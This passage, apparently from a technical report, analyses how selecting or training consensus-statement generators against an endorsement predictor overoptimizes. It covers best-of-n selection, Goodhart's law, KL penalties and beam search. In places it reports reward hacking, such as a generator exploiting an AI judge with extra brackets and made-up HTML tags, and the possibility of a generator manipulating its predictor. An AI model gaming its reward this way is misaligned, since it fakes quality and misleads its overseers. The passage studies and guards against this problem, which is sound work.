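| Share of error variance common to all five | Error variance of the average | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
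|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Half | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.27 |

The predictor with the most shared error produces the largest predicted gain and the smallest actual gain, so an operator who compared predictors by the predicted scores of their winning statements would choose the worst of the three. If half of the error variance is shared, even a group of thousands would raise the actual gain only to 1.44. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, expresses the effect of shared error as an effective number of judges, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the share of error variance they have in common. By this formula, five predictions that share half of their error variance are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

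The five predictions probably share much of their error, because one model makes them all from the same draft. If the predictor overrates polished prose, it will overrate a polished draft for every member. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a similar effect in Fermi estimation, or making rough numerical guesses. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of about 0.9 in three data sets and 0.73 in a fourth. Errors from different models had a correlation of between about 0.4 and 0.6. The parallel is loose, since a predictor reads a different opinion each time and so isn't simply answering one question five times.

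*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives two results about panels of AI judges, and the same arithmetic applies here. An error that raises all 16 drafts' scores equally makes the scores wrong but doesn't change the winner; only errors that differ between drafts can change it. Nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. The same five high predictions could result whether the draft is good for everyone or the predictor overrates it for everyone, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

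The table also overstates the benefit of averaging, because it holds the variance of the group's actual endorsement at 1. In a divided group, averaging also cancels some of the members' real reactions, because a draft that pleases one member can annoy another. Suppose each member's actual endorsement has variance 1 and any two members' reactions have a correlation of −0.1. The group average then has a variance of only 0.12. If half of the error variance is shared, as before, the best of 16 drafts has a predicted gain of 1.50 and an actual gain of 0.25. The errors are no larger than before, but the drafts now differ so little in their real appeal to the group that the errors mostly determine which one is selected. This is unfortunate because divided groups most need help finding a consensus.

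### Scoring by the least satisfied member

Ranking drafts by their lowest predicted score instead of their average changes which prediction errors affect the choice. Overrating a draft by 3 points for one of five members raises its average by 0.6. The same error raises the lowest score only if that member had the lowest score, and then only until another member's score becomes the lowest. Underrating a draft by 3 points for one member lowers its average by 0.6, but can eliminate it under the lowest-score rule. Wording that inflates all five predicted scores by 1 raises both the average and the lowest score by 1.

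The lowest-score rule is less vulnerable to one wild overestimate, but it is noisier overall. Imagine that all five members actually like the 16 drafts equally, so that every difference in score is error. With independent errors of variance 1, the winner appears to gain 0.79 under the average and about 1.1 under the lowest-score rule, though nobody likes it any better than the rest. (The lowest of five noisy scores starts out about 1.16 too low for an ordinary draft, so selection happens to bring the winner's lowest score back to roughly the right level. Someone who only compared that score with the real rating would find nothing wrong.)

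Marchenko and Somov found a bigger difference in their three data sets, where chance alone raised the best prompt's accuracy on the worst group about three times as much as its overall accuracy. Each group made up only part of the test, so its accuracy was noisier than the overall figure, much as the prediction for one member is noisier than the average for five.

They also found the opposite problem, in which the minimum hides a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 percentage points, but the minimum rose by only 2.4 points because German became the lowest. Likewise, a revised consensus statement could win over its strongest opponent but raise the lowest predicted endorsement only slightly, because another member is now the least satisfied.

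*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* did optimize for the least satisfied member, using questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's data. Its main measure of success was how improbable the statement was under a language model prompted with each member's opinion, taking the worst result in the group. A better result on that measure is a gain in predicted endorsement, so everything above applies to it.

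### How actual endorsement can fall

So far, a harder search has always produced a more popular statement, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with just three possible outputs where it doesn't. Gans describes the outputs only by numbers, but suppose they are statements about the speed limits discussed earlier. *Acceptability* is the chance that a member of the group would endorse the statement. The *spurious score* measures something, such as polish, that raises the predicted endorsement but doesn't make people endorse the statement. The predictor gives a weight of 0.6 to acceptability and 0.4 to the spurious score.

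| Statement | Share of drafts | Acceptability | Spurious score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep most limits but lower some 30 mph ones | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B: leave every limit alone | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C: an eloquent case for 20 mph everywhere | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the least acceptable statement and has the highest score, so it wins whenever it appears among the candidates. If it doesn't appear, A nearly always wins. For $n$ candidates, the expected acceptability of the winner is

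$$0.4 + 0.5\times 0.98^{n} - 0.3\times 0.49^{n}$$

| Candidates ($n$) | Chance that C is among them | Predicted score of the winner | Acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.630 | 0.662 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Having a few candidates helps, because the system can then choose A over B. The predicted score keeps rising as candidates are added, but acceptability peaks at four candidates, and from 19 onward the selected statement is worse on average than a random draft.

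This predictor would look excellent in an ordinary test. Over random drafts, its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability, and it ranks 92% of pairs of different statements correctly. The predictor in the normal model has a correlation of only 0.71, yet the search never does harm in that model. An operator therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether a decline is coming, and a modest set of test ratings could easily miss a type of draft as rare as C.

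If C were much rarer, the problem would start at a larger n, because best-of-n selection can only choose from statements the generator writes. Gans uses the example to discuss reinforcement learning, where a weak KL penalty removes this protection by letting the generator learn to write C more often.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

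### The varieties of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from its goal.

The normal model is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. This happens with any measure that isn't exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since Bayesian reasoning (here, shrinking the scores) corrects for it.

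The three-statement example shows *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. It fits a form described by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the neglected part of the relationship is small in ordinary cases. A and B have spurious scores of 0.2 and 0.3, which adds only 0.04 to the gap between their predicted scores, so ratings of those two would hardly reveal that the predictor rewards polish. C's spurious score adds 0.4 to its predicted score. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't help, because C still comes first. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline in their experiments, and their example is a reward model that extends a preference for length too far.

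*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a feature that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Statements that mention everyone's reasons may get high ratings because their positions really are compromises. An operator who noticed this and told the generator to mention everyone's reasons could get the mentions without the compromise. The speed-limit statement from the 2022 system reads a little like that, with its remarks on fuel and pollution and no lower limits. (Nothing suggests that this was the cause in that case.)

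The fourth variety, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires another party with its own aims. A participant who understood the lowest-score rule could write a more extreme opinion than they hold, so that only drafts close to their position get a tolerable score. A generator could in principle also learn to manipulate the predictor. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, but those were GPT-3 models, so their results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

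### Where the normal model is doubtful

The normal model is convenient, and it also has some empirical support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gains from optimization closely followed a formula derived by treating the task as a choice among independent normal draws with noisy comparisons ($R^2$ between 97% and 99%). But the experiments used general chat prompts and simulated preferences, and several of the normal model's assumptions seem doubtful for consensus statements.

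The calculated gain depends on the drafts differing in substance. Sixteen drafts from one generator may amount to four positions in different words. The result is then closer to the best of four, which has an actual gain of 0.73 instead of 1.25. The calculation also uses a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, while ratings do. If a group already gives the average draft a 6 out of 7, choosing a better draft can't raise the rating much.

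The size of the error probably also varies between drafts. The predictor should be less reliable on unusual statements, and larger errors produce more extreme scores. Suppose that actual endorsement has variance 1 for all drafts, while the error variance is 0.5 for ordinary drafts and 2 for unusual ones. An ordinary draft that scores 2 then has an expected actual endorsement of 1.33, while an unusual draft that scores 3 has an expected actual endorsement of 1.00. The system would pick the unusual draft. Shrinking the scores does change the choice here, if the operator knows which drafts are unusual and how much to shrink their scores.

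The assumption about extreme errors matters most. Hu and Tang found that the normal model overstated how reliable their scores were when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the frequency of very large errors determines whether overoptimizing a measure is useless or harmful. This frequency also affects how much protection a KL penalty gives in reinforcement learning.

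Finally, the equal split between real differences and error was chosen for easy arithmetic and is probably too optimistic. If the selection scores correlated at 0.71 with a participant's ratings, that participant would prefer the best of 16 drafts to a random one about 83% of the time. Bakker and colleagues' participants did so in roughly 59% of comparisons, which in the same model implies a correlation of only about 0.18. Part of the shortfall must come from noisy ratings, and part from the system choosing for the whole group rather than for each rater. Even so, the real gain from selection in that system was probably well below the 1.25 in the table.

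## Choosing how many candidates to compare and how far to train

An operator who selects among drafts must choose how many to generate, and one who trains the generator on the predictor's score must decide when to stop training. DeepMind's experiments provide direct evidence about selection only for a single draft and the best of 16. The evidence here on other settings comes from experiments that used a larger model in place of people.

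### What participants' ratings show

In the comparison described earlier, Bakker and colleagues had 530 people, in groups of five, rate single drafts and the best of 16 from the same generator. In a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between questions, the selected statements were rated higher by 0.12 in log-odds (standard error 0.047, p = 0.011). If half of the ratings for unselected drafts were "agree" or better, the share for selected statements would be 53%.

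On topics left out of training, 267 other people gave the selected statements an advantage of 0.26, which would raise the same share to 56%. This doesn't establish that selection works better on unfamiliar topics, because the two coefficients differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. The second experiment also used groups of four, which were less often divided at the start (on 37% of questions, against 51%).

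Improving the drafts helped more than choosing between them. Fine-tuning the generator, rather than prompting it with a few examples, added 0.40 on familiar topics and 0.35 on new ones. An operator with a weak generator might therefore gain more by improving the drafts than by generating more of them.

The Habermas Machine seems to have been different. Tessler and colleagues tested versions of it with parts removed, using three cohorts with a total of 1,692 participants. Looking back in 2026, they wrote that the simulated election (the predictor plus the aggregation rule) was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly. They gave no effect size, and the details are in the 2024 paper's supplement rather than its main text, so it's hard to say how far the two systems differ. One possible reason for a difference is that the Habermas Machine's predictor learned from quality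 ratings as well as rankings. A second training task taught it to tell well-written statements from badly written ones, so the election may have favored better prose as well as more agreeable positions.

*habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting that compared four ways of producing the statement. The full system won the first round, but the fine-tuned generator without an election won the second, which followed the participants' critiques. One session is weak evidence, but selection can help on average and still not help in many cases.

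Both teams used 16 drafts per selection, so these results can't show whether 8 would have done as well or 64 better.

### What more drafts cost in KL divergence

To compare amounts of selection, researchers usually convert $n$ into KL divergence from the reference model. The ceiling of $\ln n$ given earlier is a little too high, and a short argument gives a tighter one. Suppose that no two drafts tie, and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's drafts that a particular statement outscores. The statement beats $n-1$ other drafts with probability $u^{n-1}$, so selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning statements gives

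$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If drafts can tie or repeat each other, the divergence is smaller, so in practice the formula is an upper limit. The same limit applies to a Schulze election, where a draft's chance of winning depends on its rivals, because the winner can't come from a given set of statements more often than at least one of the drafts does.

Selecting the best of four drafts produces a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. That maximum rises to 1.84 nats for 16 drafts, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000. Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 takes 62 times as much computing but only about triples the divergence. Best-of-n selection is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimization, but it soon requires a lot of computing.

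### Where the gains stop in simulations

Gao and colleagues ran the experiments that most later work builds on. Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it carefully would have required many human ratings. The team instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained predictors of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each predictor, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

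With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the average gain in gold score over the unoptimized generator. In the first formula, $\alpha$ is the rate of gain at the start and $\beta$ is how fast that rate declines. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which also depend on the predictor. The team worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held when they tested it on runs with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of training, because its slope at zero is infinite.

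For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

The best-of-n formula also shows how much an operator loses by missing the peak. The table gives the share of the maximum gain that each number of drafts would achieve, depending on where the peak lies.

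| Peak at | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 64 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=4$ | 100% | 51% | −52% | −319% |
| $n=16$ | 83% | 100% | 90% | 37% |
| $n=64$ | 69% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| $n=1{,}000$ | 55% | 80% | 93% | 100% |

An operator who doesn't know where the peak is should lean towards fewer drafts, because going too far can do much more harm than stopping early. If the predictor is good enough for the peak to lie at 1,000 drafts, an operator who stops at 16 still gets 80% of the available gain. If the predictor is poor and the peak lies at 4, going to 64 produces statements worse than a random draft. These results depend on Gao and colleagues' formula, which nobody fitted to consensus statements in these experiments, but any curve that flattens out before it falls would give the same general advice.

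An operator can't find a safe KL divergence for selection and then use it as the stopping point for training. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, and it also took more to overoptimize. Some changes to the generator, such as using one synonym more often than another, can add KL divergence without affecting the score. When the team compared the methods at equal predicted scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between predicted and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

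Three other results from these experiments bear on the choice:

- Predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size, and optimizing against them achieved little. Going over the same data four times didn't help, while four times as much data did. (The team warned that one part of this, the finding that larger predictors didn't get past the threshold much sooner than smaller ones, contradicted some of its other internal results.)
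- Predictors with the same loss on test data seemed to hold up about equally well at 1,000 drafts, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. The evidence for this was weak.
- A generator of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The last result suggests that replacing an old generator with a much better one would reduce the benefit of selection without making a larger $n$ safe. But that result comes from two sizes of a model family that is now very old, and the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, which people's ratings aren't.

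### How much optimization the training data can support

More training data moved the peak in these simulations, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their theory assumes a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The predictor learns from $M$ comparisons between responses in the stock, and the optimized generator can move at most $K$ nats from the reference model. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then has an upper limit:

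$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit combines two constraints. First, moving $K$ nats can't raise a normally distributed reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, even with perfect information. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the generator can do no better than the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, more optimization can't raise the limit.

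With well-chosen comparisons and an ideal predictor, the gain is at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, provided that $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. The $\sqrt{2M}$ term appears because comparing every pair among $m$ responses takes about $m^2/2$ comparisons, so $M$ comparisons are enough to fully rank only about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses.

To test the theory, the team trained predictors on $M$ comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each predictor, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest predictor, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit the peak gain ($R^2$ = 0.992) much better than $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803) or $M$ (0.571). However, $\ln M$ fit almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the team added noise to the labels (0.954 against 0.951). The experiments therefore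 support rapidly diminishing returns to data more firmly than the exact formula.

If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, ten times as much data as Bakker and colleagues had would increase it by only 12%. The 57% increase in data in their second round would raise the gain by 2.5%, which fits their decision to stop there.

Their 10,434 comparisons give the following values for the KL divergence beyond which the amount of data, rather than the amount of optimization, sets the limit. The corresponding number of drafts is in brackets.

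| Overlap $p$ | From the upper limit | From the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 nats (57,000 drafts) | 5.0 nats (390 drafts) |
| 0.1 | 7.6 nats (5,700 drafts) | 2.7 nats (38 drafts) |
| 0.03 | 6.4 nats (1,700 drafts) | 1.5 nats (11 drafts) |
| 0.01 | 5.3 nats (570 drafts) | does not apply |
| 0.001 | 3.1 nats (58 drafts) | does not apply |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 nats (7 drafts) | does not apply |

This table can't be used to choose a setting. Its answers range from 7 drafts to 57,000, mainly because of $p$, which an operator can only guess. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Taken literally, $p$ is close to zero for consensus statements, because a statement about speed limits is never a candidate answer to a question about house prices. But a predictor clearly learns something from one question that helps with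 the next.

The table is also too optimistic for any given $p$, because Bakker and colleagues' comparisons overlap heavily. The upper limit allows for up to 20,868 different statements in 10,434 pairs. But the team showed each group six statements on each of four questions, so the roughly 1,500 training participants can have seen only about 7,000 to 9,000 statements in total, and the team kept some of those for validation. If this overlap made the data equivalent to 2,000 independent comparisons, the figures for $p=0.1$ would fall from 5,700 and 38 drafts to about 1,100 and 16.

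Another of the theory's assumptions is that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards. The team broke this assumption by dropping pairs with similar ratings and, in the second round, by collecting ratings on statements that the first predictor had already selected. The theory also assumes that each response has a single true reward, but five group members can have five different reactions to the same statement.

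Most importantly, the limits tell us how large the gain can be, but not where actual endorsement starts to fall. The ideal predictor in the theory gives every response its expected reward given the data, so optimizing harder against it eventually stops helping but never does harm on average. Real predictors can be confidently wrong about unusual text, as the 20 mph example showed, and the formula doesn't account for that.

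The real gain can also be far below the limit. With 16 drafts, the KL constraint allows a gain of up to 1.9 standard deviations. The correlation between selection scores and ratings, estimated earlier at about 0.18 from Bakker and colleagues' participants, implies a gain of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

### Searching token by token

Best-of-n selection scores complete drafts, but a more aggressive method scores a statement while the generator is still writing it. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tested this in October 2025. It used the measure described earlier, the probability that a language model (here Llama 3.1 8B) assigns to a statement's words when prompted with each member's opinion. The strongest method was beam search, which extends each of four partial statements by one token (a word or part of a word), scores the results for the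 least satisfied member, keeps the best four and repeats.

The table gives the worst perplexity in each group, averaged over three questions and three runs. Perplexity falls as the words become more probable.

| Method | Worst member's perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search, which looks up to four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with prompted Llama | 9.67 |
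| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

No people rated the statements in this comparison, so the table shows only that beam search is good at raising the score it optimizes. The original Habermas Machine was at a particular disadvantage because a different language model wrote its statements, and Llama may assign a low probability to that model's usual phrasing regardless of what the group would think of the content.

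One of the three questions was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two of the five members answered yes, two answered no, and the fifth thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. Beam search had the best score on this question by a clear margin. Its statement from the first run begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Even without a panel of raters, a reader can suspect that the two members who answered yes would object.

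The study's appendix has a second set of experiments, in which Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements for five questions. For these, the study calculated perplexity twice, once with Gemma and once with Llama, which had played no part in the writing. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods on behalf of each member, and the study recorded the worst rank in the group.

| Method | Perplexity by Gemma | Perplexity by Llama | Worst rank by GPT-4.1 |
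|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

The appendix doesn't support the main result. Beam search comes second when Gemma does the scoring but fifth when Llama does, behind even the best of 5. GPT-4.1 puts it third, only slightly ahead of the best of 5. This is what one would expect if much of beam search's advantage came from fitting the quirks of the model that guided it. It isn't proof, since the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and GPT-4.1's rankings are predictions too. (The Llama results for the best of 5 and the best of 10 match down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

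The same gap is smaller with best-of-n selection. Going from 1 draft to 20 lowered perplexity by 63% when measured with Gemma, but by 39% when measured with Llama. Going from 20 drafts to 50 raised it slightly on both measures. The best of a larger set can't score worse than the best of a subset, so the small rise on Gemma's measure presumably reflects separate random draws.

Wider beams didn't help either. Keeping eight partial statements instead of four raised Gemma's perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56. The study attributes this to the search discarding partial statements too early. If so, the search failed to find high-scoring text, which is different from overoptimization.

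Token-level search also has no ceiling like $\ln n$ on its KL divergence. If a search always returns the same 50-token statement, and the reference model gives each token a probability of one-half on average (as a geometric mean), the divergence is about 35 nats. Choosing the best of 16 drafts produces a divergence of at most 1.84 nats. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because a generator that always picks its most probable token can also be many nats from its usual random output without optimizing for anything. Still, an operator can learn very little about beam search from evidence about the best of 16.

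### A procedure for choosing

An operator can combine this evidence with a modest number of new ratings. The procedure below is inferred from the studies above, and DeepMind's teams did not test it.

1. Pick a few widely spaced values of $n$, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. For each test question and group, generate 64 drafts and score them all. The smaller values can use random subsets of the same drafts.
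2. Score the winners with a second predictor that played no part in selecting them, ideally one built on a different base model and trained on different raters. If its scores fall between 16 drafts and 64, drop 64 from the test. If they rise, continue to the next step, because both predictors could be making the same mistakes.
3. Ask new participants to rate the winner at each remaining value of $n$, without telling them which is which.
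4. Compare the average rating and the least satisfied member's rating at each value.
5. Choose the smallest $n$ whose results are within the margin of error of the best. If 16 and 64 can't be told apart, use 16.
6. Repeat the test after any change to the generator, the predictor or the aggregation rule.

Wide spacing matters because the differences are small. Bakker and colleagues needed 530 people to detect an advantage of 0.12 over no selection at all. Detecting a difference half as large with the same confidence would take about four times as many people, roughly 2,100. Trying to distinguish 16 drafts from 32 would probably waste money.

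The same ratings can serve for more than one value of $n$. Suppose that the operator has 64 drafts in order of score, with the lowest first. The draft in position $i$ wins a random subset of $n$ drafts with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{64}{n}$$

For $n=16$, the top draft wins 25% of the time, and one of the top eight wins 91% of the time. Ratings of those eight drafts, weighted by each draft's chance of winning, give a good estimate of how people would receive the best of 16. For $n=4$, the winner comes from the top eight only 42% of the time, so participants would have to rate some lower drafts as well. This shortcut works when each draft has a fixed group score, but with Schulze voting the operator has to rerun the election for every subset.

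For reinforcement learning, the operator saves copies of the generator during training and has people rate statements from each copy and from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so copies saved at equal intervals are about equally spaced in $d$, the square root of KL divergence. The operator should stop at the earliest copy that people rate about as highly as the best one.

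The test should also include the best of 16 drafts from the reference model. If the trained generator can't beat that, training has added risk, and its only benefit is that generating a statement takes less compute. An operator who can't afford new ratings has some direct evidence for using 16 drafts, though it comes from a system with a purpose-built predictor. These experiments provide no comparable evidence for optimizing further.

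## Limiting reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Operators who train the generator on predicted endorsement usually add a KL penalty. DeepMind's two systems didn't need one, so nearly all the evidence on how well the penalty works comes from mathematics and from experiments on chat, summaries and school maths. The exception is a 2026 experiment that trained a consensus generator, but on rewards other than predicted endorsement.

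### The objective and its solution

Let $R(s)$ be the group's predicted endorsement of statement $s$, after the aggregation rule has combined the members' scores. Training with a KL penalty looks for the generator $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[R(s)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, another nat is worth it only if it raises predicted endorsement by at least 0.1 points. The best possible generator under this objective is

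$$\pi^{*}(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{R(s)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$.

The solution reweights the reference model's statements by score. If one statement scores 0.2 points higher than another, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds in its favor by $e^2$, about 7. A $\beta$ of 0.02 multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

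The three speed-limit statements in Gans's example illustrate how this affects actual endorsement. Statement A is the good compromise, and B leaves every limit unchanged. C, which is rare, argues eloquently for 20 mph everywhere, and the predictor overrates it.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Predicted score | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
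| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.90 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

With a well-chosen $\beta$, training does slightly better here than the best result from best-of-n selection (0.844). But lowering $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.005 raises the predicted score by only 0.014 while acceptability drops by 0.31, and this drop can't be detected from the predicted scores.

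A $\beta$ of 0.03 suits this example only because the scores differ by hundredths of a point. If the predictor multiplied all its scores by 10, the operator would have to multiply $\beta$ by 10 to get the same generator. A value borrowed from another project therefore means little, and a retrained predictor with more widely spread scores weakens the penalty without anyone changing a setting. (Schulze voting complicates things further, since an election produces a winner and not a score. The operator would need some numerical substitute, such as the share of head-to-head contests a statement is predicted to win.)

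### Measuring divergence during training

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible statement, so operators estimate it from samples. They have the current generator write $N$ statements and compare the probabilities that it and the reference model give to each token:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\Big[\ln \pi(s_{i,t}\mid s_{i,<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{i,t}\mid s_{i,<t})\Big]$$

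Here $s_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of statement $i$, and both models also take the question and opinions as input. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same differences also make up the penalty, and that training usually applies the reward model's score at the end of the text but spreads the penalty over its tokens.

Operators should check whether their software reports KL divergence as a sum over tokens or an average. In a 130-token statement, an average of 0.02 nats per token looks negligible but adds up to 2.6 nats. The total for a single statement can be negative, but the true KL divergence can't be. An estimate that stays below zero therefore means too few samples or a bug.

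Averaging over questions can also hide large divergences on a few of them. If the divergence is 1 nat on 95 questions and 30 nats on the other five, the average is only 2.45 nats. It helps to record the divergence for each question and read the statements where it is highest. Some training setups adjust $\beta$ automatically to hold divergence near a target. Divergence then stays near the target whatever the generator is learning, so the operator should watch for changes in $\beta$ instead.

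### Whether the penalty does more than stopping early

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against a predictor of the same size. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the predicted score but didn't improve the gold score. It only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between predicted and gold scores, so they left it out of all their other experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

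If this holds for consensus statements, an operator who adds a penalty will see higher predicted endorsement at the same divergence and may mistake it for progress. Tuning $\beta$ would also matter less, since copies of the model saved during a single run would offer much the same choice as several runs with different penalties.

The penalty looks more useful in later work. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models with and without a KL penalty. The chat columns below show the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer, and the maths columns show the percentage of correct answers to school maths problems. The last row shows their own method, explained in the comparison of alternatives below.

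| Training | Chat, 0.5B model | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, AI judge as reward, 1.5B | Maths, exact check as reward, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 44.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 56.2 |

The penalty helped when the reward came from a model that the generator could exploit, but it hurt the small model when the reward was an exact check of the answer. In a similar run with a smaller model and no penalty, the generator learned to exploit the AI judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. An endorsement predictor is much more like the AI judge than the exact check.

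The chat results suggest that a penalty does more than stop training early, because all of those runs already used early stopping. However, the team searched for the best strength of each penalty, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. GPT-4.1 Nano, rather than people, supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments.

The same team tried *reference resets*, which replace the reference model with the current generator at regular intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored by a gold model, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength matched that. For one of the four models, resets made almost no difference (82.5% without, 82.0% with). Operators who use resets should also keep measuring divergence from the original reference model, since each reset allows the generator to drift further from it.

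For consensus statements, then, a penalty is probably worth including, but an operator shouldn't count on it for more than early stopping would provide.

### How a small divergence can do harm

Suppose the reference model includes a phrase like "we recognize that there are strong feelings on all sides" in 20% of its statements, and training raises this to 90% without changing anything else. The divergence is

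$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

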